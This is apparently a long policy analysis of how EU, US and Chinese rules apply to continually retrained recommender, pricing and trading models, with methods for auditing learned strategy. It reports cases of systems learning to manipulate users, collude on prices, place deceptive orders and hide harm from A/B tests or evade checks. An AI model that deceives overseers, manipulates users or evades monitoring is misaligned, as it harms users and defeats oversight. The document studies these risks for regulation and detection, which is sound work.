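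However, compute may be a poor measure of how much retraining changes a model. The California committee raised this as a problem for SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold. It compared a leaked estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, can begin to change a model's behaviour. The first figure is about 65 million times the second.

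Automated research also makes it unclear which compute to count. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory experiments. At YouTube, AI agents use the results of such experiments to choose the next ones. If those results improve a general-purpose model without a human learning from them, the exclusion doesn't clearly apply. The experiments' compute might then have to be counted, because the Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

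### A recommender built on a language model

The hardest cases for a class test are recommenders that began as language models. PLUM, which finds candidate videos for YouTube, started as a Gemini model. Because Google owns both, the guidelines would seem to treat PLUM as a later stage of that Gemini model's lifecycle. If the original model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Google would then also have to assess systemic risk from PLUM.

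A company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it changes the model significantly, which the Commission usually takes to mean using more than a third of the original training compute. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so a company adapting one would need to train on about 12 trillion more to reach that threshold. YouTube adapted Gemini with about 260 billion tokens. Two companies could have different duties for very similar recommenders because only one of them owned the original model.

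It is unclear from the guidelines whether successive modifications add up, which matters for capability creep because it is gradual by definition. A company that trained the adapted model on 2 trillion tokens every month would pass the one-third threshold in about six months if the months were added together, but might never pass it if each month counted separately.

Either company could also argue that training for recommendation had made the model too narrow to qualify. The speech transcriber supports this argument, since it produces text but does only one job. The argument would be hard to make for Kuaishou's OneRec-8B, which kept nearly all of Qwen3-8B's mathematical ability. PLUM's case is less clear because it produces only video codes when deployed.

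SB 53 would be harder to apply to a borrowed backbone. It defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself used, so a company can't become one by lightly adapting another company's model. The law also doesn't specify when a foundation model stops being one, and a backbone may be designed for the generality of output required of a foundation model while its recommendation version is not.

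Even a model that the EU covers may not be tested for strategy. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-0.6B, which learned to match price cuts in one of Tran and Yu's experiments, fits that description and so appears to meet the indicative threshold for coverage.

The basic EU duties for such a model are technical documentation, information for companies that build on it, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model as open source is exempt from the first two unless the model poses systemic risk. A shop that fine-tuned the model to set prices would use far less than a third of the compute used to train the original, so it would have none of these duties.

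### Models that stay inside the company

A feed's users receive only the output of the model that ranks their posts. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Meta could argue that it doesn't deploy GEM because the model stays inside the company, but an advertiser might say that buying an ad is using GEM. If GEM were a frontier model, Meta's duty to publish a transparency report before launching it would depend on whether the launch counted as deployment.

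A developer that keeps a frontier model internal still has some duties. In California, a large developer's published safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. New York's amended law is similar, and it also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, so regulators would at least know whom to ask.

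Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find several weaknesses in these rules. Both states require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Neither specifies which system changes require new disclosures between reports, although companies can change internal systems continuously. Regulators also can't independently find out which internal systems exist. GEM illustrates this problem, since outsiders can't tell from Meta's published figures whether the model has reached 10²⁶.

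The EU rule is clearer. The Commission treats a general-purpose model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A language model that ranked a public feed would almost certainly qualify.

Kwon and Casper mention optimizing engagement as one possible internal use of frontier models. They quote Elon Musk saying that Grok, xAI's language model, would read every post and watch every video on X, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. Since xAI also offers Grok to the public, the laws could cover the same underlying model through its public release. But SB 53's duties concern catastrophic risk, so xAI could comply fully without checking whether the feed was learning to change its users' interests.

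### Hundreds of small models

Compute thresholds apply to one model at a time. Suppose a company trains 300 ranking models separately with 10²⁴ FLOP each. Together they use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each uses only a hundredth of California's threshold. Their combined influence on users could be greater than that of one large model.

The EU count also depends on how the models learn from one another. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model in distillation but includes the compute behind inherited weights, and Meta uses both methods to pass on what GEM learns. A small model that only copied GEM's predictions would start with a count of zero, while one that inherited GEM's weights would start with the compute used to train them, even if both learned the same pattern. The original RAISE Act came closer to closing this gap because its rule for distilled models had a much lower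 cost threshold.

Rules about individual models would miss high prices that depend on how several companies' programs interact, as in Tran and Yu's experiments. Each program might look harmless on its own, and adding up their compute wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Is the class test a mistake?

Supporters of the class test can point to the harms these laws are meant to prevent. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that can only score ads can't write malicious code or explain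 how to make a pathogen.

The Commission used similar reasoning to choose which outputs count. It considers language the most versatile type of output because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A compute threshold alone could cover weather models and require their developers to write safety plans for weapons the models couldn't help build. The class test also saves regulators from examining many large but harmless systems.

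This is a good argument for excluding GEM from rules about weapons, but it is less convincing for trading models. SB 53's list of crimes includes theft by false pretences, and Byrd's simulated trader learned to place false orders that misled others, although a court might not treat spoofing as theft. The law also excludes losses in the value of equity, so whether $1 billion in losses caused by an autonomous trader counted as property damage could depend on whether the victims held shares or other assets, such as bonds.

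The laws also address behaviour close to avoiding checks, which ranking and trading systems could in principle learn. SB 53 requires developers to report when a frontier model deceives them to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A ranking model that hid a harmful effect from an A/B test would fall outside the rule because it is not a frontier model, and probably also because the harm would build up slowly across many users instead of in a single incident.

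A broader objection is that a model's class and training compute don't determine what a whole system can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. They identify three main sources: more computation when the model runs, tools and software built around it, and access to restricted assets such as classified data or specialised hardware. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

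Recommendation companies benefit from all three. Meta precomputes summaries of users' histories, YouTube has research agents, and both companies hold private records of users' behaviour. A modest model could therefore considerably influence users as part of such a system.

Goemans and colleagues also expect trouble from continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps changing and might drift from safe to unsafe behaviour. They treat this as mostly a future problem because today's language models are largely static, but ranking models already keep changing after deployment. They are also concerned about the combined effects of many AI systems, such as cascading failures in financial markets, which nobody could predict by testing one model.

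The paper's argument has limited application here because it is about frontier models and recommends adding to model-level rules rather than abandoning them. It is a stronger argument against relying on a single test before launch than against the class test. Continual learning, for instance, would be a problem even for a general-purpose model that passed every legal test.

Without the class test, a law covering every model above 10²⁶ operations would perhaps reach GEM and a few other giant ranking models, but not the small pricing and trading programs for which the evidence of learned strategy is strongest. GEM's developers would have to assess whether it could help build weapons or evade human control, but they could leave any tendency to make users more predictable unexamined. To cover these systems usefully, a law would need a different trigger, which a later section considers, and duties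 that fit the harms they could cause.

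## Which other rules apply, and do they track retraining?

Many of the systems that frontier AI laws leave out already come under other rules, which don't depend on compute thresholds or class tests. EU platform law covers a feed if enough people use it, financial rules cover a program if it sends orders to a market, and labour rules cover a dispatch system if it assigns work. These rules apply even if the model is narrow. But most of them require a review only at fixed intervals or when a company makes a notable change, and nightly retraining may never count as one. Few require anyone to look for strategies the system has learned.

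### Large platforms in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. The assessments are due at least once a year and before a company deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Companies must also reduce the risks they find and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

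Under the DSA, a nightly update probably doesn't count as deploying a functionality, because it only changes the weights behind a feature that users already have, though a new objective for the whole feed might count. At the pace of YouTube's research agents, a company could run some 5,000 experiments between two annual assessments without any single one having a critical impact. The company could still detect their combined effect in the annual assessment, but only if it compares the current system with an earlier one, which the DSA doesn't specifically require.

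The public sees the results late because platforms must send their reports to regulators as soon as they finish them, but have three months after receiving the audit to publish, according to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. The first batch was due by 25 November 2024. Nineteen platforms and search engines published reports, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* concludes that this round fell far short of its potential. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which covers elections and civic discourse, found no substantive evolution in the reports published a year later, though feeds changed much more than the reports did over that year.

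The DSA also gives outsiders some access. Regulators can require a large platform to explain how its recommender works and how the company tests it, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study systemic risks. This data could include retraining dates and past test results, which earlier investigations of feeds lacked. But researchers still couldn't retrain the feed, so they couldn't run the general test for strategy. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that researchers' access to data at TikTok and other platforms wasn't really working (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

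### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings, its version of formal charges, that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and describes it as harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

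The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argue that a sequence of hundreds or thousands of similar videos does harm that no single video does. They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

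*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company acknowledges that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. But TikTok doesn't rate this risk separately. It includes the risk in "Online Engagement Risks", a broad category that also covers social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rates the whole category Medium-High before safeguards and Medium after them. The assessment contains little about what the feed shows people after a first video, how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

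The main safeguard is "dispersion" models, which are meant to break up runs of similar videos. The report doesn't state how much repetition they allow. Its evidence for the lower rating includes the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. As Isola points out, dispersion acts on videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether it works. The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

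Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it chooses videos and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. The Commission also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular testing of the algorithm, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

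If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, though Ströbele Romero notes that past DSA fines have been far lower. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works and its commitment to safety. It can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes its decision, which has no fixed deadline. The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

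Nothing in the published findings suggests that TikTok's feed plans ahead. A model that predicts interest from past viewing would produce the same pattern, as it did with Meta's scam ads. The effect of tapping "not interested" may fade simply because one tap counts for less as new viewing data accumulates. The Commission doesn't need to settle the cause, because the DSA applies to harmful effects whether a person chose them or a model learned them. That makes the DSA easier to enforce against a system that nobody fully understands, but the case may end without anyone finding out what the feed learned.

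The remedies could still affect the strategies these systems learn. Dropping viewing time would remove much of the reward for keeping people watching, whether directly or indirectly. Regular testing, if frequent enough, would keep up with retraining better than anything in the annual assessments.

TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to an internal review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes. Comparing that group with other users is the kind of measurement the 2025 risk assessment needed. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the feed had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

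Platforms open to minors in the EU already have to protect minors' safety and privacy, and Commission guidelines from July 2025 include adapting recommender systems for this purpose (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision.

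### California's limits on feeds for minors

California's SB 976 restricts feeds directly and requires no risk assessment. Platforms may not show minors an "addictive feed", meaning one personalized from their past behaviour, without a parent's verifiable consent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and requires companies to assess whether a user is a minor from 2027.

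SB 976 covers a personalized feed no matter how often its model is retrained. The law doesn't require anyone to check for strategic behavior either, but it may prevent some, because it restricts the use of the records that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender needed to polarize users.

Meta, Google and TikTok are challenging SB 976 as a violation of free speech. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block it while the case continues. He accepted that a platform expresses a view when it bans self-harm content, but called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. Meta has argued that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Davila refused a second request later that month (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif.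 Kids Algorithm Law*).

The companies then took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the court that the law also violates teenagers' right to receive speech (Mackey's *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026)). California filed its defence of the law in early October (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)).

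The mirror comparison oversimplifies feeds. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, the ranked feed changed whom people followed and some of what they believed. This doesn't necessarily help platforms claim feeds as their own expression, because it is hard to call these changes a company's expression if nobody there chose them.

### The EU AI Act beyond general-purpose models

The AI Act also regulates narrow systems used for certain purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to class the recommenders of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but negotiators dropped that amendment. MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* raises the possibility that another part of the law could cover recommenders. The high-risk list includes employment, the management of workers and "access to self-employment". The scope of that last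 phrase is unsettled, but many people now earn a living from videos or services that customers find through recommenders.

Other work-related systems are easier to classify. The list includes AI intended to place targeted job ads or to assign tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. Meta's system for delivering job ads may therefore qualify. A dispatch system that learns which trips suit which driver probably would too, but one that uses only location and time might not.

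Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system once it is in use. For employment uses, providers carry out the required assessment themselves. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other listed uses.

The Act deals with retraining more directly than the DSA does. If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. A provider could declare nightly retraining on new data, with fixed performance limits, and then retrain for years without another assessment, even if the system developed a strategy within those limits.

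Another rule comes close to covering the problem that Krueger and colleagues studied. It requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This would apply to a dispatch system that sends fewer good jobs to one group of drivers and then learns from their low earnings. But the rule is about bias, so a system that made users more predictable without treating any group unfairly could comply.

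The ban on manipulation applies to every AI system, including recommenders, and has been in force since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A technique that has this effect is banned even if the company didn't intend it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone designing them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

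That makes the ban the clearest EU rule against learned strategy, but it would be hard to use against a feed. An investigator would have to show that the technique was manipulative, that it impaired people's decisions and that the harm was significant. The harm from a small push spread over millions of people might not count as significant. The ban also doesn't require testing, so a company that never looks for such a strategy breaks the law only if the strategy exists and meets all the conditions.

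### Trading firms and banks

EU rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, apply when a program decides details of an order, such as its price or timing, with little or no human involvement. A firm must test the program and get approval from a person designated by senior management before first use and before any substantial update. The firm starts the program under preset limits on its orders and positions. It must also review material changes to its live trading systems, validate those systems every year, and keep a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

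Firms largely decide for themselves whether retraining counts as a substantial update. Updating the weights on last night's data looks minor, but Byrd's simulated trader learned to place deceptive orders with no change to its code or objective. The annual validation would apply either way, but a program can make many trades between validations.

Trading rules come closer than platform rules to requiring firms to look for strategic behavior. Firms must show through testing that a trading program doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets, and they must run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation. EU market-abuse law prohibits orders that give false signals about supply or demand, even if nobody meant them to. The US law against spoofing in futures markets defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, which is hard to apply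 when a program learned to do this without its owner's knowledge.

This kind of surveillance would miss tacit collusion in which traders hold back, because each order they place looks normal and the evidence lies in the orders they didn't place. It also wouldn't necessarily catch the behaviour the Bank of England warned about, in which a model learns to profit from market stress. To catch that, a firm would have to test how its program behaves when it can profit from stress.

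The main US safeguard is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block obviously mistaken orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. They must review these controls every year, but the rule doesn't require a new review when a trading model changes.

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, over a failure in August 2012. Technicians had installed new code on seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent millions of unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Limits on orders are a good defence against that kind of accident, but a program that earned a little extra from many small, deceptive orders would stay well below the limits.

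In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The new version recommends validation and continued monitoring in proportion to a model's importance, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a bank's pricing and trading models but not its chatbots, which is almost the reverse of what the frontier laws cover. The guidance isn't binding, and it deals mainly with whether a model is accurate and suited to its purpose, both of which could be true of a collusive model.

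None of these financial rules covers a petrol chain's pricing software. That leaves competition law, which may not cover tacit collusion and is usually enforced only after prices have risen.

### Dispatch systems and platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organize work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, such as who gets a job and what it pays. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

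Platforms must tell workers which kinds of decisions their systems make and which factors matter most, including how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. They must do so when work begins and again before introducing changes that affect working conditions. A human must be able to explain important decisions and review them on request. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it.

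The directive doesn't apply in the UK, but its rules would have helped answer some of the questions left open by the audit of Uber's pay there. For example, Uber would have had to disclose its switch to algorithmic pay and the main factors the algorithm used, though not the system's objective or past versions.

These rules also handle gradual change poorly. Platforms must consult workers' representatives about substantial changes in how they use automated systems, and a weekly update to a matcher like Uber's is unlikely to qualify. The company may not know that an update affects working conditions until months later. The two-year evaluation would cover about a hundred such updates at once.

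The directive doesn't mention learned strategy, but it prohibits platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. If a matching system had learned to offer fewer jobs to drivers who turn some down, as some Uber drivers suspected, the rule might apply even though nobody had designed the practice. The directive doesn't cover software that only buys stock or predicts the paths of warehouse robots.

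### China's algorithm register

China has regulated recommendation algorithms as a category since March 2022. Its rules cover personalized feeds, rankings, search results, and the dispatch systems that assign orders to couriers. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file its algorithm with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, where the company uses it, and the company's self-assessment. If the filed information changes, the company must update it within ten working days.

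Ordinary retraining probably needs no new filing under the Chinese rules, because it leaves an algorithm's type and purpose unchanged. Companies must regularly review their models, data and results, but the rules set no interval. They also may not set up models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and this ban could apply to a strategy that a feed had learned. Fines under the rules reach only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), although other Chinese laws carry heavier penalties.

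### Approving future retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed system for approving model updates before they happen. Since the law changed in December 2022, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

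A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The method has to cover where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve and how updates will reach users. For example, the maker of software that detects a heart condition from a scan might plan to retrain it every quarter on scans from new hospitals, and to release a version only if it misses no more cases than the authorized one on a fixed set of test scans. The maker couldn't use the plan to release a version that failed this test, and would normally need a new application for the software to detect a different condition.

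The effect of applying this to a feed would depend on which earlier version each new one is compared with. In the earlier video feed example, average sessions grew by 12 minutes over two years, or about one second a night. Even if all the growth came from the 150 tested launches, it averaged about five seconds per launch. A plan that let each version lengthen sessions by up to 1% over the previous one (18 seconds at the start) might never have stopped a release. Capping total growth at 10% above the authorized version would have allowed three minutes, which the feed would have used up in about six months at a steady pace.

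Medical software is easier to check than a feed. Doctors can often establish whether a scan showed the condition, and the software doesn't usually change who has it. There is no correct session length to test a feed against, and the feed influences the people on whom the company would test it. Companies also update feeds every night or every few minutes, so the checks would have to run automatically. Even then, they would miss changes that the plan doesn't measure. The cap in this example would have stopped the feed after six months, but it wouldn't have revealed that the feed had learned to open with unfinished serials.

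| Rules | What brings a system in | Does retraining trigger a review? | Must anyone look for learned strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly EU users, for the strictest duties | Rarely; yearly assessment, plus one before critical new functionalities | No, but platforms must assess how recommenders affect systemic risks |
| California SB 976 | Personalized feeds for minors | No | No |
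| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027 for employment) | A listed use, such as assigning tasks based on behaviour | Only if the change is substantial and not declared in advance | No, but providers must address biased feedback loops |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Any AI system | No | No, but the ban can cover learned techniques |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Automated decisions about orders | If the firm considers the update substantial; yearly validation | Partly, through tests for unintended behaviour and surveillance for manipulation |
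| US market access rule | Brokers with direct access to an exchange | No; yearly review of controls | No |
| US bank guidance (not binding) | Models that banks use, except generative and agentic AI | Depends on the model's importance and the size of the change | No |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Automated management of platform workers | Rarely; evaluation at least every two years | No, but platforms must evaluate effects on workers |
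| China's algorithm rules | Recommendation and dispatch algorithms; filing if they can influence public opinion | Only if filed details change; regular self-review | Partly, through a ban on models that cause addiction |
| FDA change control plans | Medical device software | Not if the change follows the authorized plan | Only if the plan includes a test for it |

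## How could learned strategy be detected and overseen?

Only the company that runs a system can retrain it without giving it credit for the later effects of its actions, and none of the rules in the previous section requires the company to do so. Other methods can provide partial evidence from a live system, and some work without the company's help.

| Method | Component it can help show | Access needed | What it misses |
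|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen older models | Planning, by dating when a behaviour appeared | Stored models and their inputs | Why the behaviour appeared |
| Long-run holdout groups | Changing its own future inputs; avoiding checks, if harm appears after ordinary tests end | Control over which model serves which users | Changes that reach both groups |
| Automated test accounts | Planning; avoiding checks | An ordinary account | Effects on real people |
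| Regret audits | Anticipating rivals' reactions | Prices, sales and a range of possible costs | Whether high prices come from strategy or poor learning |
| Performative power | Changing its own future inputs | Volunteers, or results of past experiments | Whether the system uses its power |

### Old models and held-out users

A company can store each week's model and later run several versions on the same requests. If this week's model opens the feed with an unfinished serial and last year's doesn't, the behaviour appeared in between. With 52 stored models, engineers could find the week it appeared in six comparisons by halving the range each time, as long as the behaviour appeared once and stayed. They could then look at what else changed that week.

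Storage is a minor obstacle, since 52 copies of a five-terabyte model take up 260 terabytes. Keeping old models working is harder, because they can't run if engineers have removed the data fields they use. They also weren't trained on new videos, so some differences between old and new models will only reflect the old ones being out of date.

To find out how a model changes people, a company needs a holdout group, a random set of users whom it keeps off the new versions. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter kept on a chronological feed. That design measures the effect of ranking as a whole. To measure the effect of a year's retraining, a company would have to keep the holdout group on last year's model.

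Long tests can catch harm that short ones miss. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first, which looks like success, but later they leave. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) simulates a new algorithm that increases the number of users for two periods and then permanently reduces it.

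But the two groups in an A/B test don't stay fully separate. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Cong and colleagues, 2023) shows that competing algorithms affect each other's results when each trains on data the other generated. The paper reports this "symbiosis bias" in a large test on a global recommender. Separating the data reduces the bias but leaves each algorithm with less training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that effects also spread between groups through friends, because people on one version respond to posts that friends on the other have liked.

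### A year of weekly retraining

Suppose a company retrains the model behind a video feed every week. At the start of the year, it saves a copy of the current model and uses that frozen copy all year for a random 1% of users. Everyone else gets the live model. At the end of the year, the company shows both groups some randomly chosen videos. Each model predicts which of two random videos a user will watch for longer. Guessing would be right half the time. The results are invented for illustration.

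| Correct predictions | Held-out users | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 60% | 64% |
| Live model | 66% | 73% |

For held-out users, the live model's predictions are correct six percentage points more often than the frozen model's. The live model never chose videos for these users, so it can't have made them more predictable. The six-point difference therefore comes from better prediction, including the benefit of more recent data.

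The frozen model predicts regular users correctly four percentage points more often than held-out users. The model was not updated during the year, and the two groups started out alike and experienced the same outside events. A year on the live feed therefore seems to have made regular users easier to predict.

*Performative Power* gives a formula for this split. If φ is the frozen model and θ the live one, the live model's error is

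PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)],

where R(φ, θ) is the live model's error on people as the frozen model left them. The part in brackets is steering, which here means any effect on people, planned or not. In the example, error falls from 40% to 34% through learning, then to 27% through steering. But three of those last seven points appear only when the live model makes predictions about regular users, and may simply reflect having trained mostly on their records. Engineers could check by training two copies of the model on equal amounts of data, one from each group.

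The frozen model's weights are a year old, but its inputs still include each user's recent history, which the live feed has shaped. The sleep-reminder experiment suggests that the data a system has about people can produce a lasting effect even if their tastes haven't changed. Very little new data can be enough, since Luo and colleagues report that the platform boosted at most one reminder per treated user and only about 18% of the treated group saw one. To reduce the live feed's influence on these inputs, the company could give both models only the user's reactions to earlier random videos.

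Even a real four-point change wouldn't prove strategy, because ordinary retraining also changes people, as in the earlier coin example. The company would need a third group, served all year by a second model that starts from the live model's weights and also retrains every week, but gets credit only for immediate responses. The company would also have to choose new designs for this second model by their immediate results, or selecting among designs could bring the strategy back.

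If the frozen model scored 61% on the twin's users, only one of the four percentage points would have appeared had the system received no credit for later effects. The other three would be good evidence of learned steering. If the frozen model scored 64%, ordinary retraining would explain all four.

This design would mostly miss the influence of creators who tailor their videos to the live feed, because they change what both groups see. Greater predictability also isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who discovers a love of chess becomes easier to predict. The company would have to ask users whether they were happy with the change.

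Keeping a holdout group would have a fairly small effect on the business. If a year of launches gradually raised a business metric by 6%, held-out users would be about 3% behind on average over the year. With 1% of users held out, the company would lose about 0.03% of the metric, half the gain that YouTube considers enough to justify a launch. The twin would take more resources, because it needs its own training pipeline. Withholding updates can also hurt users, as TikTok's control group suggests, so safety fixes should go to everyone.

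### What outsiders can measure

Outside researchers can rarely run such experiments. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes large platforms as "walled gardens", which leave many researchers to rely on laboratory surveys and simulations. Outside researchers can, however, create automated accounts that follow a script, such as watching every football video to the end and skipping everything else.

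A scripted account's tastes never change, which makes some learned strategies easier to spot. If the feed kept showing an account that watches football videos it always skipped, long after its tastes were obvious, and then returned to football, that would resemble the three-phase policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. It could also be random exploration, so researchers would need to check whether the same order appeared across many accounts.

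Researchers could look for a system that evades checks by comparing what it shows scripted accounts with what it shows volunteers who have nearly identical viewing records. A difference would not prove evasion, because platforms deliberately treat suspected bots differently. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports a more general criticism of automated audits: feeds reflect preferences learned from many users, so researchers can't attribute amplification to the algorithm unless they control for user behaviour.

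A browser extension allows experiments on real people. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used one to measure performative power, which is how far a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Formally,

P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] across users u,

where z(u) is what a user does now, z_f(u) is what they would do if the company took action f, and dist is the size of the difference. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) Any one action gives a lower bound, because the company might have a more effective one.

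The extension randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 people over five months, covering about 57,000 searches, and hid each page for about 40 milliseconds while rearranging it. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. If people originally clicked the top result 40% of the time, a 42% cut would be about 17 percentage points, so performative power on this measure would be at least 0.17.

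A company with little performative power has little reason to steer its users. *Performative Power* proves that a model trained in the ordinary way does at most 4LP worse than the best possible model, where P is the company's performative power and L is how sharply the error can change as the data change. Using this result to rule out a strong incentive to steer requires an upper bound on P, but experiments like this one provide only a lower bound. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that one search doesn't affect behaviour in the next. That is reasonable for measuring clicks, but it leaves out the delayed effects that a long-term strategy would depend on.

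### Auditing prices

Outsiders can study a pricing program through the prices it charges and the sales that follow. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, propose testing each seller's calibrated regret, the extra profit it could have made by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one. When both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.34 a period but could have earned 0.41 by undercutting the other, so each has a regret of about 0.07, compared with zero at the competitive price.

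A simpler test would compare a seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Suppose a shop charges £10 on weekdays and £14 at weekends, but would have earned more at weekends by charging £12. It might still earn more than it would have at any single price, and so pass the simpler test, but it would fail the calibrated one. Hartline and colleagues also construct a market in which one seller manipulates another's learning program into charging high prices for long periods. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and both pass the simpler test.

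For each period, the auditor needs the actual price and sales, the prices the program could have chosen, and the probability of it choosing each one. An earlier version of the audit required every possible price to have some chance of being chosen. The new version lets sellers avoid some prices, but it assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller that never tries lower prices may struggle to pass.

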